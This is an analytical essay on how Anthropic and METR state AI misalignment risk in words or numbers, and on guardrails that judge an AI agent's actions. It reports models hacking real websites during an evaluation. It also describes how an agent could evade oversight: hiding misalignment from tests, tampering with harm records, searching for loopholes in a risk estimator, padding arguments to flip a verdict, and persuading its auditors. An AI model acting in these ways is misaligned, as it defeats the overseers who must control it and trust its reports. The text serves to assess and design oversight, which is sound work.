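where $P_i$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $i$ occurs, $H_i$ is the harm to be expected if it does, and $U_i$ is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents or limits.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if the conditions that trigger it are narrow enough for tests to miss.

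| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would anyone limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, allowing for how likely it is | Likely |

Anthropic covers the rest of the total by claiming that its list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

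The formula can't be wrong, because any natural misalignment on the listed pathways has to be one of these kinds. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about the size of the risk. Like a good checklist, it helps by making the writers address each kind and by showing a critic which claim supports which term. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead began its argument with prior expectations, followed by the results of an alignment assessment, which makes it harder to see what each piece of evidence contributes to the total.

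Combining several verbal estimates into one is harder to check. "Very unlikely" in the second row rests on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave and the particular training that Anthropic used each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. With numbers, a reader could redo the combination and see how much the result depends on independence.

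### The claim that supports the others

These lines of evidence are not fully independent, because several depend on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it.

Claim 1 supports an inference that Anthropic makes repeatedly in the report, from "we have seen no sign of severe misalignment" to "there probably is none", but it doesn't fill any cell in the table. The inference works only if Anthropic would have noticed a misaligned model. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the analysis that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

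Evidence of covert capabilities would undercut, in the safety-case sense, many arguments at once. Even when a conclusion rests on eight numbered claims, a single failure could undermine most of them, so a reader who counts the claims may overestimate the conclusion's support.

### Multiplying "low" by "low"

Anthropic doesn't give the words numerical ranges that readers could put into the formula. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "low" means anything from 1% to 10%. The product of two "low" factors then runs from

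$$1\% \times 1\% = 0.01\% \quad \text{to} \quad 10\% \times 10\% = 1\%$$

A single "low" probability is uncertain by a factor of ten, the product of two by a factor of a hundred, and the product of three by a factor of a thousand. The product of two lies between 0.01% and 1%. The hospital's threshold of 0.2% is within that range, so a manager who received only the two words couldn't decide whether to allow the clean-up.

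The product is also too small if the failures tend to happen together. Suppose two failures each have a probability of 10%, and half of each 10% comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false, in which case both happen. The probability of both is then at least 5%, not the 1% that multiplying gives. This error is harder to notice when the probabilities are given in words, because "low times low" sounds like "very low" even when the failures are connected.

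Expected harm adds a different problem because it is an amount, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, rather than a probability. "Low" might mean low compared with human extinction or with an ordinary industrial accident, so two readers could agree on every probability in the formula and still disagree about whether the expected harm is low.

The words do convey an order. Anthropic thinks pervasive misalignment is less likely than things it calls merely "unlikely", and it is less sure that anyone would limit the harm from it than from the other two kinds of misalignment. It also says it is less confident in its claim about context-dependent misalignment than in its claim about pervasive misalignment. These comparisons could help a researcher decide what to investigate next, but they wouldn't help someone who has to meet a numerical limit.

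### Why "very low" became "low"

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. But in the report itself, Anthropic reasoned that its claims still implied a "very low" risk on the listed pathways and probably supported that rating overall. It chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

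Raising a rating for this reason is usually right when the risk is very small, as Ord and colleagues showed for calculations that might contain a flaw, though it can look like confusing likelihood with confidence. In an invented example, the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.35% |
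| 20% | 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08% |

The overall risk triples even though no claim inside the argument has changed. If the border between "very low" and "low" were at 1%, the rating would change too. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell which figure changed, and the remedy depends on that. The developer needs better safeguards if harm has become more likely, but needs better evidence first if the argument has become less trustworthy. Anthropic gave its reason, so a careful reader of the whole report can tell which of these happened.

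More simply, the total also could not be "very low" because a sum of risks is at least as large as its largest part, and Anthropic rates one part, engineered misalignment, as "low". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, points out that this rating alone makes the total at least "low". Anthropic could reply that it meant "low" as an upper limit, so the actual risk could be lower. Readers cannot tell which interpretation is right without numerical ranges for the words.

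When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it found the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This wording records that the risk rose, but not by how much.

| Assessment | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 report | Very low |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
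| August 2026 report | Low |

The third entry needs an extra clause because the risk had risen but the word for it had not changed. The table shows the direction of change, but the rise between February and August could have been by a factor of two or fifty. The scope also changed. The pilot's nine pathways included leaks that harm the developer, but the August report dropped that pathway. The heading changed from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August.

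Anthropic has also changed a rating in hindsight. Mowshowitz notes that the August report, in its part on chemical and biological weapons, reclassifies one of February's risks from "very low" to "low". That part also discloses a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the rating in public. But the February rating described a period in which the filters were off for those chats, so its confident wording was based on a mistaken understanding of the facts, and a numerical estimate with the same basis would have been wrong too.

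### Objections to the August argument

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the report and thinks it reveals a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but objects to its argument. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an "accounting identity" but doesn't know how anyone would measure its terms, and adds that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", but readers can't tell whether this is a disagreement with Anthropic about the danger or only about the word.

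One objection is that a developer can't infer that a problem is absent just because it saw none. In an Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. This weakens the assumption that Anthropic would notice a problem. It doesn't show that the models have covert capabilities, because the problem went unnoticed without anyone hiding it.

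Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that people would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. The third factor in the formula applies only if such misalignment exists, which would mean that training and testing had failed to reveal it. A developer whose tests have failed that badly is probably wrong about its other safeguards too. This seems right. The probability that the safeguards work has to be estimated on the assumption that the tests missed the problem, which is easy to overlook when each factor has its own heading and its own reassuring word.

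The eight pathways are open to a similar complaint, because Anthropic chose them and then explained how it had dealt with each. Its success with them is little evidence about dangers it didn't think of. Mowshowitz compares this with testing a model on the questions used to train it. A fairer test would be to have outsiders propose pathways after Anthropic had finished its safeguards, then count how many the safeguards covered.

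Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic had presented its best arguments, had expected them to be stronger, and so became modestly less confident that the risk is low. This is a legitimate way to use argument strength as evidence, because a weak case from a well-informed advocate suggests that no strong one is available. It works less well when the advocate has to withhold material, and Anthropic redacts parts of its reports.

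### A conclusion METR accepted on other grounds

METR's review of another part of the February report, on the danger of AI automating research, shows why it helps to grade the reasoning and the conclusion separately. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model.

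METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. Earlier research by METR had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

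METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had done so.

A single rating of "very low" would have made the report look sound, and a single rating of "inadequate" would have made the model look dangerous. From the two separate judgments, Anthropic can see that it should improve its surveys, and everyone else can see that they need not be alarmed about this model. But readers still can't tell from these judgments how low METR thinks the risk is.

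The value of a reviewer's agreement depends on what the reviewer could see. A reviewer with only the company's report can check whether its reasoning is coherent, but not whether the company left out unfavorable facts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication. For its updated review of the same section, METR could also draw on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier exercise.

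METR has also written its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk that AI agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI start operating outside their developers' control. A single assessor can at least use the same words in the same way for several companies, which separate company reports can't guarantee.

### The threshold with a number in it

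Anthropic uses a number in one of its safety thresholds, though it measures the speed of AI progress rather than the probability of harm. The August report treats it as an early warning if AI makes AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to help.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

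The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but left out the most important fact, how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR could point this out because both the estimate and the threshold were numbers. If the threshold had been "substantial acceleration", Anthropic could have said that it hadn't been reached, and METR would have had no estimate of 1.97 to compare with that claim.

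In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which is meant to come before the danger. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up, putting the rate of capabilities progress at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, but perhaps not all of it, so the figure isn't quite the one in Anthropic's threshold.

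A range from 1.3 to 3 leaves open whether the true figure is above 2, but it can still guide a decision if people consider the consequences of each mistake. Treating the warning as triggered too early means doing some safety work sooner than necessary, but doing so too late could leave no time for that work.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where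 the research is heading. They also show that a numerical threshold is imprecise unless it specifies what it applies to and when.

A number also doesn't let outsiders check the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who could see the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. The public therefore has few of the reasons behind the estimate and its range. For misalignment, it has many pages of reasons but no estimate.

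### What the EU code accepts

European rules wouldn't require Anthropic to replace its words with numbers, since signatories of the EU's voluntary code may report a risk in words or numerical ranges.

A regulator learns much more from a numerical risk estimate than from a verbal rating. Suppose one developer reports a "moderate" risk, and another reports a 1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage. The second report implies an expected loss between €10 million and €500 million. That is a wide range, but the regulator can compare it with a limit, another company's estimate or next year's figure. The regulator can compare the first report only with other uses of the word "moderate", and two companies may mean different things by it.

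### Why write a word, and why write a number

The best reason to use words instead of numbers is that a developer may have no number it can defend. Anthropic writes that probabilities concerning the automation of research are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". If it published a figure anyway, readers would mistake a personal judgment for the result of a tested model, which is Gold's objection to Hubinger's 10%.

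Anthropic gives numbers where it can measure something. In one of its tests, models try to find the cause of problems that its staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic stops giving numbers when it moves from what a model can do to how likely a catastrophe is, which is the step with the least evidence.

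This is an argument against a point estimate, but not against a range. A team that can't agree on a probability can publish the lowest and highest figures its members gave. Anyone who insists on "low" over "medium" must already think some probabilities are too high to be believable. The argument for stating probabilities is stronger than usual in Anthropic's case, because its formula uses multiplication and addition, which have no clear meaning for words. Anthropic could at least say what range of probabilities each word covers.

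With numbers, readers could compare one report with the next and see whether a change of word reflected a small movement across a boundary or a large increase. They could also hold the company to what it had written. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to reword a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it, and the August report did update its thresholds for research and for weapons. A company can change a numerical limit too, but the change is easier to notice because everyone can see when a 1 becomes a 5, whereas the meaning of "low" can widen without any edit to the text.

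Anthropic could also score its forecasts of events more common than catastrophes, as the hospital's reviewers could with near misses. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it could give the probability that, before the next one, it will discover a serious incident it had missed, METR will find a critical flaw in the argument, or it will have to raise one of its own ratings in hindsight. The last of these happened within six months of the February report, so Anthropic could already have scored a forecast made that month.

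## When an AI system makes the judgment

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions in a day. People can't review that many one by one, so software has to judge each action before the agent carries it out. Researchers have designed such software to use arguments or probabilities, and have begun to measure how well language models can supply them.

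### A medical agent with safety rules

John Fox's group in London developed the logic of argumentation. His book with Subrata Das, *Safe and Sound* (2000), describes how to build a medical agent that watches for hazards while it works. Fox and Das argue that checking the software for errors before use isn't enough, because a patient's condition can change in ways the designers didn't foresee.

The agent works in a cycle. If it finds something abnormal, such as weight loss in an elderly patient, it sets itself the goal of explaining the finding. It lists possible explanations, collects arguments for and against each, and commits to one when the arguments are strong enough. It chooses a treatment in the same way, turns the treatment into a plan and carries it out. The results change what it believes about the patient, which may start the cycle again.

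General safety rules supply further arguments and can create duties. The cancer drug cisplatin, for example, can damage the kidneys. A rule to prevent foreseeable side effects would require the agent to schedule extra fluids, and a rule against making side effects worse would give it an argument against adding another drug that harms the kidneys. The agent can apply both rules without knowing the probability of kidney damage.

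Parsons, Fox and their colleagues wanted to do without such probabilities because standard decision theory needs a complete set of probabilities and values for the outcomes, which is impractical for tasks that involve common sense. They planned to use arguments to explore risks that are possible rather than probable, and to work out how to reduce them. This approach suits dangers that have no track record. But nearly anything is possible, so an agent that stopped for every possible hazard would never act. Somebody has to decide which hazards are serious enough to stop for, and that decision is partly a rough judgment of probability.

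Because the agent keeps the grounds of every argument, it can show afterwards why it acted. If it refused a request at the hospital, it would give a reason staff could act on, such as that nobody has rehearsed the clean-up on live data. The stored arguments determined the agent's action, whereas a language model's explanation of what it did is not guaranteed to describe what produced the action. The trials of CAPSULE and RAGs are little help in judging how safe an argument-based agent would be, because those programs advised doctors, who could ignore them.

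### A guardrail made of probabilities

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be above a threshold. Nobody knows the true probability, because it depends on which theory of the world is right.

They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. A vote could give the wrong answer if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't be higher than that. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail uses Bayes' theorem to calculate each one's plausibility from the data.

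It then ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps, and the guardrail rejects the action if the bound exceeds the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound at any step, as long as

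$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where the last term is the probability of the true theory before any data. A small $\alpha$ therefore gives more assurance, but it also keeps more far-fetched theories.

Suppose the hospital begins with three equally likely theories about the live data. After some supervised runs, it assigns an 80% probability to the data being much like the test data (a 0.05% risk of harm per run), 19% to it being somewhat different (0.3%) and 1% to it being very different (5%). These figures are illustrative.

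| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Bound on the risk | Assurance that the bound holds | Verdict at a threshold of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Much like | 0.05% | 10% | Allow |
| 0.016 | Much like, somewhat different | 0.3% | 95% | Reject |
| 0.003 | All three | 5% | 99% | Reject |

The weighted average of the three theories is about 0.15%, which is below the threshold, so a hospital that trusted its figures should allow the run. But the guardrail blocks it at any useful level of assurance. Raising the assurance level from 95% to 99% also makes the bound about seventeen times higher, because the calculation then includes a theory that almost nobody believes.

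A simpler version applies when the data are independent and come from an unchanging source. After enough data, it is sufficient to find the theory with the highest product of plausibility and probability of harm, and to use that theory's probability of harm. In this example, that theory is "somewhat different", at 0.3%. But the hospital couldn't rely on this version, because the proof doesn't give the amount of data needed and an agent's own actions change what it observes.

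Both proofs assume that the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero. If nobody thought of it, the guarantee fails, much as the thalidomide trials gave no protection against a danger that nobody had considered. Listing every conceivable theory doesn't solve this. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, 95% assurance would require an $\alpha$ below one in twenty million, and the guardrail would keep so many strange theories that it would block almost everything.

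The guardrail also depends on reliable records of harm. An agent could tamper with the records to leave out harm, and the data would then favour the theory that only *recorded* harm counts over the correct theory. Before the first tampering, both theories fit the data equally well, so with a small enough $\alpha$ the guardrail will probably keep both. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

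### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and a hidden pattern determines which features raise the payout. The agent learns about the 1,024 possible patterns by playing. If a single payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable levers are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasts up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

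| How the guardrail estimates the risk | Explosions | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true pattern | Almost none at strict thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all patterns | None at strict thresholds, many at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true pattern |
| Highest risk, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost every lever |
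| Highest risk, $\alpha$ near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions reduce it |

With an intermediate $\alpha$, the guardrail did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the simple average. So the bound had no clear advantage in this game, although averaging comes without a guarantee.

With a large $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theory promised, but the overestimates came from safer levers. It usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. Anyone who tests a guardrail should therefore count its errors on dangerous actions separately.

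The game also made the method easier to apply, because the true pattern was always on the list and a computer could calculate every probability exactly. Neither is possible for a hospital database. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the calculation, but they don't yet know how to correct for the network's errors. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI system that predicts and explains instead of acting and could serve as such a guardrail.

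### A thousand small risks

Even the guardrail that knew the true pattern allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be 93%. The hospital's threshold is much lower, but the agent may run far more often. At 0.2% per run, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 independent runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

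| Risk per run | Chance of at least one harm in 1,000 runs | Average net gain from 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 86% | 0 units |
| 0.1% | 63% | 500 units |
| 0.01% | 10% | 950 units |
| 0.001% | 1% | 995 units |

The last column shows why the threshold can be reasonable. At a 0.1% chance of harm per run, the hospital will probably suffer a harm over 1,000 runs, but on average the gains outweigh the losses. That reasoning works if the losses add up and the hospital can carry on after each one, but it fails if a single harm would close the hospital or kill someone, since the gains from the other 999 runs can't make up for that.

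A guardrail can handle repeated risks by keeping a running total of them. The chance of at least one harm is never greater than the sum of the separate risks, whether or not they are independent. The hospital could set a yearly limit of 1% on the total and require a person's approval once the agent reaches it. At 0.01% per run, the agent would reach the limit after 100 runs. A running total also catches an agent that splits a dangerous job into many steps, each of which passes on its own.

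Risks that share a cause need a different precaution. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the agent has a hidden fault that causes harm in one run out of 20, and that without the fault it never causes harm. The risk of a single run is again 0.2%, and the chance of any harm in 1,000 runs is only 4%. But if the fault exists, the hospital should expect about 50 harms in those runs. Stopping the agent after the first harm would prevent nearly all of them.

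An agent that judges safety by weighing arguments also needs to remember its earlier runs. If it judges each run separately, it will find the same arguments on the thousandth run as on the first. A safety rule could limit the number of runs between human checks, but without some estimate of the risk, there is no good way to choose between a limit of ten runs and a limit of ten thousand.

### Can language models supply the probabilities?

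The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, sooner than expected, the results no longer showed a clear difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14).

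The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. But a contest with live opponents gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters were still human. Pooling all 274 bots gave a much worse result than pooling the best ten, so averaging many models does not remove the need to select good ones.

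Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten the price they received. A system can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to what other people already think, but the hospital has no market price for its agent's next action.

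A guardrail's forecast is also conditional, since it estimates how likely harm is *if* the agent acts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. These forecasts are harder to score because nobody learns what a blocked action would have caused.

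Matching superforecasters on the Brier score doesn't prove that a system is well calibrated, because the score also rewards discrimination. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of such results, describes a language model that scored 0.0999 on 177 past questions, while a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.0952. After a correction that rescaled the model's probabilities, much as Mandel and Barnes rescaled those of Canadian analysts, its score improved to 0.0934. Poor calibration seems to have hidden some of the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Critics couldn't reproduce the result on other questions, and the model's web searches may have revealed some answers. Without any correction, the small panel that Barrett and colleagues tested was better calibrated than human forecasters, so calibration has to be checked for each system and each kind of question.

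Good average scores are weak evidence that a model estimates very small probabilities accurately, and those probabilities matter most here. A model that gave 0.05% for a risk of 0.5% would barely worsen its Brier score, but it would wrongly clear the hospital's run. A reader also couldn't tell from the figure alone if the model had overlooked the difference between the test and the live data.

An agent can make such errors more frequent by searching for them. Suppose the estimator wrongly clears 1% of dangerous actions, and the agent tries up to 100 dangerous versions of a plan, stopping when one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is about 63%. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of search for loopholes among their unsolved problems. The hospital could limit the number of attempts and treat a series of rejections as a warning about the agent.

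### Computing a verdict from generated arguments

Language models can also write the arguments and leave the verdict to a formula. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, which may have arguments for and against them in turn, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. The formula combines the strengths on each side by Bernoulli's rule, which Fox and colleagues had also used, then moves the claim's starting score towards the stronger side. With a starting score $s$, combined support $F$ and combined opposition $A$, the result is

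$$s + (1-s)(F-A) \ \text{ if } F > A, \qquad s - s(A-F) \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the claim is that the clean-up is safe enough to run, with a starting score of 0.5. The clean test runs support it with strength 0.6 and the backups with strength 0.4, for a combined strength of 0.76. The unfamiliar live data count against it with strength 0.7 and the near miss with strength 0.5, for a combined strength of 0.85. The final score is 0.455, just below 0.5, so the system rejects the claim.

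A reader who disagrees can change one strength or add an argument and see how that affects the verdict, which isn't possible with a bare probability. Freedman and colleagues found that their system judged true-or-false claims about as accurately as models that answered directly or reasoned step by step.

But the formula, like a simple count of reasons, is easy to manipulate. If the agent adds five weak arguments in its own favour, each of strength 0.2, its support rises from 0.76 to 0.92 and the verdict becomes 0.536, which is a pass. The verdict also isn't a probability of harm, so the hospital can't compare it with 0.2%.

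### How well models judge proposals

These systems depend on the model's ability to tell a strong argument from a weak one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test published in August, measures something close to this. The model being tested has to identify which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by an AI model.

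At first, the researchers' individual preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only judgments they felt strongly confident about. Sometimes one of them had misread the text. More often they had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or valued importance and novelty differently. Anthropic explains that the right answer is unclear when people disagree, so the test concentrates on cases where they agree.

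| Who judged the final 92 pairs | Agreement with the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Other experienced researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Fable 5, the best model, at maximum effort | 60% |
| Fable 5 at low effort | 48% |
| The weakest leading model | 41% |

Someone who guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result is barely above chance. All the other leading models Baig and colleagues tested scored within that range.

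Some of the errors came from how the proposals were presented. Swapping the order of a pair changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A guardrail that weighs arguments should at least present them in both orders and send the case to a person if the verdict changes.

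The test measures agreement with ten researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded, and research proposals differ from safety arguments. Models might do better on a narrow question about a database with clear records. But the result is no reason to trust a model's unaided opinion of which case is stronger.

### When the agent argues its own case

If software sends difficult cases to a person, the agent's argument has to inform that person without misleading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI can be, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

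Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

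The AI's advantage came largely from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among less informed people).

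The participants were members of the public discussing policy, and trained engineers reviewing a safety case with the logs in front of them may be harder to mislead. The effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But it would only need to last until an official approved a deployment, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it.

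The hospital can reduce this danger by limiting how much the agent may write. But a limit only reduces the agent's persuasiveness to about that of a champion debater, so someone also has to check its claims. If the agent writes that staff can restore the database in two hours, the software should refuse the request unless it includes the log of a full restoration.
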